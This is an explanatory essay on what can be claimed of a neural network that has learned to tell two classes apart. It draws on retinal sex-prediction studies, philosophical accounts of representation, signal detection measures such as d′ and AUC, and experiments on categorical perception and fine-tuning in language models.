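# What it means for a neural network to know a discrimination

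## What can be claimed of a network that has learned to tell two things apart

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable quantities to turn one list of numbers into another. Engineers set those quantities by running the program on examples and correcting it, and seldom write rules for it to follow. A network trained this way can acquire a discrimination, which means it comes to respond differently to two classes that it used to treat alike. Some computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers say only that the network's output has changed, others that the network represents the difference, and a few that it knows or understands the difference. These claims need different evidence.

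Retina specialists cannot readily tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to do this on 173,819 photographs from 84,743 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. On photographs of other participants, the network's answer matched the recorded sex 86.5 per cent of the time. Before training, it would have done no better than chance. The clinicians who built it could point to regions of the eye that seemed to matter, but they could not name the features its answers depended on, which leaves open what the network has learned.

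Even the name of the property needs some care. The sex labels came from a central registry, and some participants had later updated them, so they mix official records with self-description. For one photograph in the test set, the participant's genetic sex differed from the reported sex, and the network's answer matched the genetic sex, which the scoring counted as a mistake. A single image proves very little, since a network that misses about one photograph in seven might have missed this one anyway. But it illustrates that an answer is right or wrong only relative to a target property, the difference in the world that the network is supposed to discriminate, and that someone has to specify this property first.

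### How such a network works

A digital photograph is a list of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each point. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the familiar example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's input is the 784 numbers of a grey picture of 28 by 28 points, and its output is ten numbers, one for its confidence in each digit. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A typical layer turns a list *x* into σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds constant offsets and σ is the fixed function.

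The weights are the quantities that training adjusts. They hold whatever the network has learned, and they stay the same from one photograph to the next once training has ended. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. It changes with every photograph and shows how the network handles that particular eye.

One can cut a network in two at any layer. Li and colleagues write the network as *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁, where *f*₁ maps the input to the activation at the cut and *f*₂ maps that activation to the output. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding calls the two parts the upstream and downstream systems. Much of the argument about what networks represent concerns what passes from the upstream system to the downstream one, and what the downstream system does with it.

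Training on labelled examples usually begins with random weights. The network receives a photograph and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this for a very large number of examples. In deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, nobody specifies which features to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* says that engineers program the relevant features into the machine in this kind of training, which was true of many older systems but is false of deep networks. Both approaches have been used in the retinal case. An earlier group, whose work Korot and colleagues describe, measured features that people had chosen, such as the angles between blood vessels, and fed these to a statistical model,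 which performed less well than the network did on the raw picture. Because the labels are the only guide in training the network, it can come to use any feature of the picture that helps to predict them, whether or not that feature has much to do with sex.

Fine-tuning means further training of a network that has already learned something else, usually on far fewer examples. It is common with language models, which are networks that take in text as tokens (words and pieces of words). Their first and longest training, called pre-training, needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. BERT, an older language model, learned to fill in words that had been hidden from it. To have it judge grammar, engineers attach a small classifier to its last layer and fine-tune the combination on sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The resulting network, much like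 the retinal network, has a fixed output for each class.

GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, and it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. None of these outputs is reserved for a particular class, so a discrimination shows up only as a difference in how the model continues two texts. Anything the model writes about itself also comes from these outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask a language model about the distinctions it draws, but not to ask a classifier that can only output "male" or "female".

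### Telling apart, sorting and naming

In psychology, *Psychophysical and cognitive aspects of categorical perception* (Harnad, 1987) distinguishes discrimination, the ability to tell whether two stimuli are the same or different, from identification, the ability to label a single stimulus correctly. Discrimination can be finer than identification. For example, a digital watch can label an event only to the nearest second, but its internal pacemaker makes finer distinctions and could in principle be used to tell which of two events within the same second came first.

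A slightly broader usage is more convenient for networks. Discrimination is responding differently to members of two classes, whether or not anything names the classes. Categorisation is assigning an item to a class, usually by giving it a label. The retinal network does both, because its training tied the response to a label from the start. A language model can discriminate without categorising. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines giving GPT-3 a sentence in which the doctor tells the patient "she was unwell", then asking who was unwell. The model answers "the patient", but answers "the doctor" if "she" is replaced with "he". Its response varies with the gender of the pronoun, although no one has asked it to sort anything by gender.

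Usage in the literature does vary. In a later paper, Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, stretches "categorisation" to cover any systematic difference in how an adaptive system responds to different kinds of thing, with or without a name. He adds a condition that is useful for networks. Sand also moves one way when the wind blows from the east and another way when it blows from the west, and nobody credits sand with categories. A learner differs from the sand in its history: it once failed to respond differently, it produced outputs by trial and error, and corrective feedback improved them. Learning in this sense presupposes that there is such a thing as a mistake, and for sand there is none. The retinal network has the right sort of history. (Whether a program that only receives photographs is the autonomous, sensing and moving system that Harnad has in mind is less clear.)

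A learner may have come to draw a finer distinction, or it may only have attached a name to one it could already draw. Research on perceptual learning addresses this question in people. Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, defines the subject as lasting changes in an organism's perception that are caused by its surroundings and help it cope with them. In one kind, differentiation, people learn to tell apart stimuli that they previously could not. Wine experts learn to taste whether a glass of Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle, and Japanese speakers can learn, with suitable training, to distinguish English /r/ from /l/.

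It is unclear whether chick sexing, the sorting of newborn chicks into males and females, is another instance. Harnad reports that its grandmasters say it takes years of supervised training, with no short cuts. But Biederman and Shiffrar found in 1987 that college students with no experience could sort photographs of chicks nearly as well as experts after reading one short page about the relevant shapes. Goldstone notes that a sceptic could say the students had learned to see such shapes long before, and the page merely linked them to the words "male" and "female", but he leaves the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction when it says that someone who comes to believe that a musical movement is a scherzo, but hears it exactly as before, has changed a belief and not a perception.

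Performance alone often fails to show which of the two has happened. Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, begins with a radiologist who sees a cancer where the patient sees a grey muddle. The radiologist has acquired both beliefs about what certain patterns mean and the ability to discriminate and categorise finely by eye. Jenkin points out that when the evidence is purely behavioural, as it is for infants and animals, training may have altered the content of perception, its format, the experience itself, or only the link from perception to action. Naming and seeing also affect each other. In experiments that Goldstone describes, people first learned to sort squares into categories by one dimension and then judged whether two squares were physically identical. Learning the categories had made them better at noticing differences along that dimension, especially at the boundary between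 the categories.

The same problem is easier to study in networks. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Perceptual Learning*, observe that network models of supervised perceptual learning both create new perceptual components and reweight existing ones. Work on language models draws a corresponding contrast between teaching and elicitation. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), fine-tuning can either teach a new capability or bring out a latent one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for small networks of a standard kind, that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pre-training while leaving the older features intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to *d*, the dimension of the input, whereas learning the same model from scratch takes more examples the more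 features there are.

Another simple check is to freeze all the weights of a pre-trained network and train only a small classifier on top. If the classifier can sort the two classes, the pre-trained network must already have separated them in some accessible way, and the new training added little more than their names. Li and colleagues add a further condition. They count a model of the world inside a network as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input. For example, tables of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of social and geographical facts, so a network that receives such tables may not have learned the map itself.

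### Six claims, from the weakest to the strongest

When someone reports that a network can now sort two classes it could not sort before, they might be claiming any of the following.

1. The network behaves differently towards the two classes. It does so on new examples, and more often than chance would explain. One tests this by counting answers. The claim is modest, because many mechanisms can give the same answers: Li and colleagues remark that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

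2. It responds to the target property and not to a stand-in. Any feature of the input on which the response depends is a cue. If a clinic happened to photograph most of its male patients with one camera and most of its female patients with another, the tint of the picture would be a cue that works in that clinic and nowhere else, which is to say a shortcut. The tests here alter the input, or take data from a place where cue and property come apart. The retinal network did worse at another hospital, which had a different camera and many more diseased eyes.

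3. Its activations carry information about the property. Taken barely, this follows from the difference in behaviour. If every signal has to pass through a certain layer, the output cannot vary with anything of which that layer retains no trace. The claim becomes interesting when it says where the information is and how easily something could read it out, and researchers test it with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations.

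4. The network uses that information. A probe may find something that the rest of the network ignores. To find out, researchers intervene, which means that they change the activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as it should.

5. It can report the distinction, or use it in some other task. For a language model one can ask, and then compare the answer with the behaviour. The retinal network has no means of reporting anything beyond its verdict, though engineers could try to reuse its layers for another purpose.

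6. It knows the distinction. No single experiment bears on this, since philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires beyond getting things right.

The gap between the last claim and the others is easy to underestimate. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When researchers altered the part of its activations that encoded the state of the board, its predicted moves changed accordingly, which is good evidence that it acquired this information and uses it. Kenneth Li, who led the experiment, explicitly declined to infer understanding from the analogy he used to present the result. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, took the same work to support the view that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand. Both accepted the experiment but disagreed about what it justifies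 claiming.

Later claims on the list do not always include the earlier ones. An intervention can show that an internal state drives the retinal network's answers without showing whether that state tracks sex or a shortcut correlated with it. Conversely, a layer may encode the target property very well while the network's output depends on something cruder.

### When an activation counts as a representation

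People tend to use the word "representation" both for claims about encoding and for claims about use, which causes much apparent disagreement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes the word's meanings by separating four aspects of an internal state.

The state may carry information, which means only that it depends statistically on some feature of the world. That information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the layout is useful and the texture of the walls is not, but texture becomes useful if the rat tries to climb out. The information may also have a usable format, one that the rest of the system could process. And the state may actually be used, so that it affects what happens downstream.

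It is easy to confuse whether information is useful with whether it is in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, which is highly relevant to most of what an animal does. But several further stages of the brain have to process those signals before a simple readout could recover that information. By a simple readout, researchers usually mean a linear one, which takes a weighted sum of the signals and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Conversely, the details of a wall's texture might be easy to read out this way but of no use to a rat.

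Baker and colleagues use these aspects to define three levels of talk about representation. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, so any non-constant function of the data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the state must causally affect behaviour or another part of the system.

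The same result can therefore count as a representation in one field but not in another, even if everyone accepts the measurements. Baker and colleagues cite work on a network that learned only to name the objects in pictures. A linear readout could recover an object's pose (how it was turned) from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output. A machine-learning researcher working at Level 1 will say that the middle layers represent pose, and must say the same of the input, since the picture contains that information. A neuroscientist at Level 2 will pick out the middle layers, because only they hold the information in a usable format, but may still hesitate because pose is a nuisance variable for a network whose task is naming. A philosopher at Level 3 won't call it a representation until someone shows that altering the pose information changes the network's behaviour.

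Baker and colleagues stress that the higher levels are not better and that each level has drawbacks. Engineers can use Level 1 to compare the mathematical properties of activations without first settling philosophical questions, but Level 1 provides no way to classify a response as an error. Many people see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a face-sensitive region of the brain responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1, the region would correctly represent "face or outlet". Its response to the outlet would count as a misrepresentation only if we added that the region's function is to detect faces.

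Level 2 allows for mistakes, but it relies on the researcher's assumptions about what the system is for and what it could read. An encrypted file is usable by anyone who has the key. Similarly, a probe supplied by the researcher may read information that the network's next layer cannot read or reads differently.

Level 3 requires interventions, but these can leave the content of a state undecided. Biologists have known for decades that one part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, yet they still argue over whether its activity means "food" or "small moving object". Frogs also strike at a cardboard cut-out with a shape and movement similar to a worm's, which suggests that they rely only on features the two share. Similarly, even a perfect intervention on the state behind the retinal network's answers might not settle whether that state means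 "female" or "has whatever vessel pattern usually goes with being female".

When Baker and colleagues presented the scheme at a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level they thought about representation at and which level they published at. The answers varied, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they thought at. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a pattern readers of this literature should expect, in which the author has causal use in mind and the experiment shows decodability.

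### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes a more demanding test that combines several of these aspects. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Harding accepts this usage but thinks it cannot support the explanations they want to give. Saying that a model made an error because it mistook a noun for a verb implies that something inside the model stood for the word's part of speech, and did so incorrectly. On Harding's account, the pattern of activations that a system produces at some layer, across all the inputs of the task it performs, represents a property if the pattern meets three criteria.

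The Information criterion requires that the pattern carry information about the property. BERT's activations meet this criterion for part of speech if one could work out from them whether a word is a noun or a verb.

The Use criterion requires the system to use this information to perform the task. Harding's imagined GPT-3, which answers "the doctor" for "he" and "the patient" for "she", may do so because it represents the doctor as male. For that explanation to hold, the activations must correlate with the stereotype, and the downstream layers must use them to work out whom the pronoun refers to.

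Misrepresentation requires that the activation for some input could, in principle, represent the property incorrectly. Suppose that BERT, after fine-tuning on grammar, rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might propose that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, its internal state misrepresented the word, and that error led it to reject the sentence. Harding offers these cases as toy examples, and the real causes of such errors are surely more complicated. Still, the explanation could be true or false, and researchers cannot find out which without an account of what it means to represent a part of speech.

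In Baker and colleagues' terms, Information belongs to Level 1 and Use to Level 3. Usable format needs no separate criterion, because any information the downstream layers use is already in a format they can use. Harding proposes testing the criteria by using probes to alter activations, but whether such alterations isolate the right thing is disputed.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories can combine differently, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. One such theory, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, helps explain where the standard of error comes from. For Shea, a state represents something when the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task, and a task is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The makers of an artificial network define in the loss exactly what counts as doing well, which seems to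 make its task easy to identify. Harding warns that current practice blurs this, because developers pre-train and tune a language model with different objectives, and people then set it tasks for which nobody trained it.

The retinal network should be a simpler case because it had a single objective. Its state represents sex, in Harding's sense, if it carries information about sex, if the later layers use that information to reach their answer, and if it can be wrong, as when a man's photograph produces the state that women's photographs usually produce. However, the training history does not clearly settle whether the network was wrong about the participant whose genetic and reported sex differed. The loss rewarded agreement with the reported label, and by that standard the network's answer was an error. But reported and genetic sex presumably agreed in nearly all the training photographs,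 so the same corrections would have stabilised a response to either one.

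## Measuring how well the network tells the classes apart

The usual evidence that a network behaves differently towards two classes is its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. But accuracy also depends on the make-up of the test set. Women made up 56 per cent of the UK Biobank test set that Korot and colleagues used, so a program that always answered "female" would have scored 56 per cent without using the picture. In a clinic where nine patients in ten were women, it would score 90 per cent. If the retinal network made mistakes at the same rates as on UK Biobank, it would score about 88 per cent in that clinic, lower than the program that gives everyone the same answer.

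Averaging the accuracy for women and for men removes this problem, but the average still hides response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the input. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether language models can decide when a request calls for an external tool. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models told the two kinds of request apart about equally well but need opposite corrections.

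A different error arises when photographs of one patient appear in both the training set and the test set. Retinal vessel patterns are about as individual as fingerprints, so a network could recognise the patient and reproduce the label it had learned for them. Korot and colleagues kept all of a participant's photographs in the same set and tested the network on photographs taken later than those it was trained on.

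### Hits, false alarms and d′

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate ability from bias. Either class can be chosen as the signal. If the signal is "female", the hit rate *H* is the share of women's photographs that the network labels "female", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of men's photographs that it labels "female". Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is the hit rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

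The theory assumes that each photograph yields a single number, the evidence for "female", and that the answer is "female" if the number exceeds a threshold. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, though their number comes from a simple statistical model, not a neural network. Their index combines 42 measurements of the retina into a score between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). Among 1,653 healthy eyes from a Japanese island, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. The averages are therefore about 1.3 standard deviations apart. This distance, called d′ ("d-prime"), does not depend on the threshold.

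One can estimate d′ from the answers alone:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A network that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures bias and is negative when the network is biased towards answering "female". Since *z* is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers adjust those rates slightly, commonly by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases in the corresponding class.

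The two measures can change independently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as signals and refusals as the positive response. System prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, mostly changed how readily the models refused and had less effect on how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Someone who looked only at the rise in refusals of unsafe requests might have concluded that the models had become better at recognising them.

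If a network outputs a graded score, we can plot its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at each threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen photograph of a man. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Under the assumptions described below, d′ = √2 × *z*(AUC).

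An AUC well below 0.5 means that the system orders the classes the wrong way round. Laubrock (2026) found this in *Represented but misread* when he asked language models whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. The confidence ratings of the smallest commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt, while human readers reached 0.82. A general preference for answering "human" cannot explain this, because it would shift the threshold for all messages alike. The model was discriminating in the sense that it responded differently to the two classes, but it was usually wrong.

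Computing d′ from one pair of rates assumes that the evidence in each class follows a normal curve and that both curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports unequal widths in every language model it examined, on the task of separating the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1 when the widths are equal, but some of the models had slopes near 0.5. When the widths differ, d′ depends on the threshold, so the AUC, which assumes nothing about the shape of the curves, is safer.

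d′ also reflects different sources of spread in people and networks. Part of the spread in a person's evidence comes from the person, who may answer differently when shown the same picture twice. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same picture every time, so the spread comes from differences among the pictures. Its d′ therefore describes the network together with a particular population of pictures, and we have no reason to expect the same value for another population.

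### What the retinal scores show

On UK Biobank photographs, Korot and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.8 per cent and a specificity of 83.6 per cent. Their other figures imply that "female" is the positive answer, so the false-alarm rate is 16.4 per cent and d′ = 1.22 − (−0.98), or about 2.2. The AUC of 0.93 gives 2.1, so assuming equal widths makes little difference here. At Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, sensitivity was 83.9 per cent and specificity 72.2 per cent, which gives d′ = 0.99 − (−0.59), or about 1.6. The criterion barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.20, so the lower score at Moorfields reflects poorer separation of the classes rather than a change in bias.

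Chance is an unlikely explanation too, even though the Moorfields set contained only 252 photographs. A standard approximation puts the 95 per cent interval for d′ at roughly 1.2 to 1.9 there and 2.0 to 2.4 on UK Biobank. (The second interval is a little too narrow, because many participants contributed more than one photograph.)

The cause is harder to establish because several things differed at once. Moorfields used a newer camera from the same manufacturer, its patients were older, and 42.9 per cent of the photographs showed disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides the sharpest vision. The network was right on 85.4 per cent of the photographs without foveal disease, close to its UK Biobank score, and on 69.4 per cent of those with it. This suggests that disease mattered more than the camera, though the group without foveal disease had only 144 photographs.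 Disease may have obscured something the network needed, or some of the photographs may have been of kinds that were rare in its training data. These scores also do not establish whether the network relied on a shortcut, which requires a different kind of test.

Korot and colleagues also ran the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Sensitivity was 82.6 per cent and specificity 71.2 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Poor image quality was thus enough to lower performance as much as the move to Moorfields did, which makes the change of hospital seem a less likely cause of the earlier drop. d′ was still far above zero in all three sets, so the network discriminated in each of them.

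Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) started this line of work with *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained ten networks on nearly 1.8 million photographs from UK Biobank and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and averaged their outputs. The AUC for sex was 0.97 on test patients from each source, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7. Korot and colleagues say this result withstood external validation, which overstates it, because both sources had also supplied training data. The result does show that a network can do very well on the eyes of mostly diabetic patients if its training includes many such eyes. This fits the idea that unfamiliar disease caused much of the trouble at Moorfields.

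Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, reproduced the finding with their own network, which reached an accuracy of 82.9 per cent on UK Biobank. They report the split between training and test data as shares of the images and do not mention whether both of a person's eyes were kept in the same set. Their result is closer to the AUC of 0.97 than it looks, because with classes of equal size and a well-placed threshold, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 per cent. Yamashita and colleagues cite that AUC as 97 per cent accuracy. The 80.4 per cent "accuracy" they give for their own method also seems to be an AUC, since they used AUC to measure accuracy.

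More recent studies have used smaller, more carefully chosen samples. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar, so that a network could not easily use these to guess sex. With 2,071 training photographs, two networks with different earlier training reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Because these results were slightly better than those of earlier studies with small training sets, the researchers suggest that diseased retinas may contain extra differences between the sexes. But their earlier study of healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.73, which is well inside the margin of error of the new results. Other researchers have studied the front of the eye. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models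 to predict age* reports AUCs for sex of 0.88, 0.81 and 0.73 from three kinds of image, with the highest from pictures of rings reflected in the cornea.

| Study and test photographs | Reported result | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues, both sources | AUC 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Korot and colleagues, UK Biobank | hits 88.8%, false alarms 16.4% | 2.2 |
| Dieck and colleagues, UK Biobank | accuracy 82.9% | 1.9, if there was no bias |
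| Korot and colleagues, Moorfields | hits 83.9%, false alarms 27.8% | 1.6 |
| Korot and colleagues, poor-quality UK Biobank | hits 82.6%, false alarms 28.8% | 1.5 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, measured features | averages 0.35 and 0.64 | 1.3 |
| Delavari and colleagues, matched diabetic patients | AUC 0.72 and 0.75 | 0.8 and 0.9 |

These values make it very unlikely that the original result was an accident of one laboratory's data. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the largest training set in the table is more than 800 times the size of the smallest and the populations differ.

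### Tests borrowed from the study of perception

The retinal tests require a label. Psychologists can also test discrimination without labels, by presenting two stimuli and asking whether they are the same or different. Because a person may lean towards one answer here too, many experiments use an ABX test, in which A and B are different stimuli and the person says which of them X matches.

Most networks cannot answer such a question, so researchers compare activations instead. *fastabx* (2025), which describes software for this purpose, counts a trial as a success if the activation for X is closer to that for A, which belongs to the same class, than to that for B. The score is the share of successes, averaged over conditions. The researcher can hold some properties fixed and vary others. In the retinal case, one could take A and B from a man and a woman of similar age, photographed with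 the same camera, and take X from a third person, photographed with a different camera. Grouping pictures mainly by camera would then not improve the network's score. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) uses such comparisons to measure separately how language models distinguish languages and how they distinguish meanings. The method does not require training a classifier, so the result cannot come from a classifier's own learning. However, the result describes the network's internal states, which its answers may not reflect.

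An experimenter learns more about behaviour by varying the strength of the evidence in small steps and plotting how often the subject gives one answer. The plot is a psychometric curve. A steep curve means that small differences in the evidence change the answer, and the point where the curve crosses one half shows the bias.

Dong and colleagues built such a scale for language models. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3. For a score *s*, they fitted the rate of "yes" answers as σ(*a*(*s* − τ)), where σ is now an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *a* is the sensitivity and τ is the crossing point. Among 44 models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but the crossing point did not depend on size alone. Two releases of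 one model, both with 24 billion weights, had crossing points on opposite sides of zero.

The curve was steep between −1 and 0 and flat on either side, so a tool that would help greatly got no more "yes" answers than one that would help a little. The models responded to the direction of the evidence but not to its size. Neither a single accuracy figure nor d′ would have shown this.

Graded stimuli can also reveal categorical perception, in which people distinguish equal physical steps more easily across a class boundary than within a class. For example, English speakers are better at telling a /ba/ from a /da/ than at telling apart two /ba/ sounds that differ physically by the same amount. Learning can produce the effect, as in Goldstone's experiments with squares. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, reproduced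 it in a small network, whose internal distances grew between classes and shrank within them.

In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) ran the test on image networks. They made a series of pictures that changed gradually from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9, and measured the distance between a network's activations for neighbouring pictures. Before training, the distances were roughly equal along the series. After the network had learned to classify digits, they peaked clearly where its answer changed from 4 to 9, and the peak was sharper in deeper layers. They then trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs and tested it on a loop of pictures that ran from one dog to a cat, a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. Early layers responded most to changes such as a tongue coming out of a mouth. In the last layer before the decision, only neighbours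 on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary remained far apart.

They also explain why this should happen. Let *x* be a position along the series. For a small step δ*x* and a decoder that makes the best possible use of the activations, d′ = |δ*x*|√*F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*), the Fisher information, measures how strongly the activations respond to small changes at *x*. A small change can alter the correct label only near the boundary, so a network that has to classify with noisy or limited activations does best if *F* is large there, and it can lose detail elsewhere with less harm to its accuracy.

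The comparison with the untrained network matters because a peak at a boundary can have other causes. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) examined how six language models process numbers. In all six, activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict. The effect did not appear at 15, or at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures, where the language has two categories but the numerals do not change length. Cacioli concludes that a change in the form of the input, here an extra digit, is enough to produce the effect. Only two of the five models tuned to follow instructions could say, even roughly, where one-digit numbers end and two-digit numbers begin.

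The experiment also shows a practical limit of d′, which can't measure differences between pairs when a model is almost always right or is at chance. Cacioli had planned to compare d′ for pairs within and across the boundary, but four models were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time about which number was larger, and the other two were at chance.

### When a network fails to show an ability

A low score may be due to the test rather than the network. Harding and the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the ability even if he fails in a badly lit room. He may lack it even if he succeeds, because he might have memorised these particular vases or the forgeries might happen to be in worse condition. Philosophers and linguists similarly distinguish competence, what someone can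 do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion.

According to Harding and Sharadin, a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's output probabilities. A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They do not assume that models have intentions.

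An evaluator tests this by changing the input. The output should change when the edit matters to the task and otherwise stay the same. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model told to always say "57" fails the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. The evaluator repeats this for many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. If few attempts remain, the evidence is weak.

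This method has a problem when applied to discrimination. To test whether a network is trying to judge sex, we would replace a man's photograph with a woman's and see whether the answer changes. But if the answer changes whenever the sex changes, and never otherwise, the network already separates the classes perfectly. The test for trying is therefore almost the same as the test for succeeding. They are not quite the same, because the labels could be reversed. A language model that consistently called human texts artificial and artificial texts human would count as trying and failing, although it could tell them apart. With a language model, one can also change the question, for instance from who wrote a text to whether it concerns sport, and check whether the answers change accordingly. This check isn't possible with a classifier that has two fixed outputs.

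Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour cannot always show what a model is aiming at, and that researchers may have to examine its internal states. On their analysis, researchers can establish that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, but they must search widely for such conditions before concluding that it lacks the ability.

Measuring this ability also requires deciding what belongs to the task. The retinal network scores lower on blurred photographs, much as Kevin has trouble in a dark room, and this seems a poor reason to deny that it can tell the sexes apart. Its lower score on eyes with foveal disease could be treated the same way. But if someone proposed to use the network at Moorfields, where such eyes are common, the task would include them, and the relevant ability would be the weaker one.

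### Revealing an ability or installing one

When a language model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the second prompt has often revealed an ability the model already had, but it can also supply information the model lacked. Cacioli gave language models seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". Without further information, the models' activations showed no sign of an order among the words. When a preamble listed the words in order, the activations reflected that order. The models could already use such a list, but the distinctions between these particular words came from the prompt.

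Because fine-tuning changes the weights, Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model. They add that if very little further training produces an ability, that is indirect evidence that the old model had it, and they suggest measuring how hard the ability was to bring out by the amount of computation the training used. This measure is useful but imperfect, because a network might learn a simple new cue from a few examples.

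In signal detection terms, a shift in a model's criterion may reveal an existing ability, but a rise in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that training has installed a new one. Dong and colleagues found that adding a suitable direction to a model's activations moved its criterion, and that training it to imitate the altered version made the shift permanent, without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity, but the sensitivity of a model's answers can also rise because the model starts to use a distinction it had already encoded.

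Laubrock found such a case. Probes he trained on the activations of several language models could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated statements. Several models that had only been pre-trained did not use this information in their answers. After the further training that turns such models into assistants, the answers improved greatly. That training mostly changed how the models turned what they encoded into an answer, although in one of the four models he traced, changes in how it encoded the statement also contributed strongly.

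In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages its judgements were reversed, as were those of a probe trained on news texts using the original model's activations. Fine-tuning had changed the activations at the text itself only slightly. These results are good evidence that the examples mainly taught the model to use a difference it already encoded. They also show that the ability fine-tuning brings out may fall short of the one its designers wanted, because the model had learned to use a difference that identifies AI writing in news but misidentifies it in chat.

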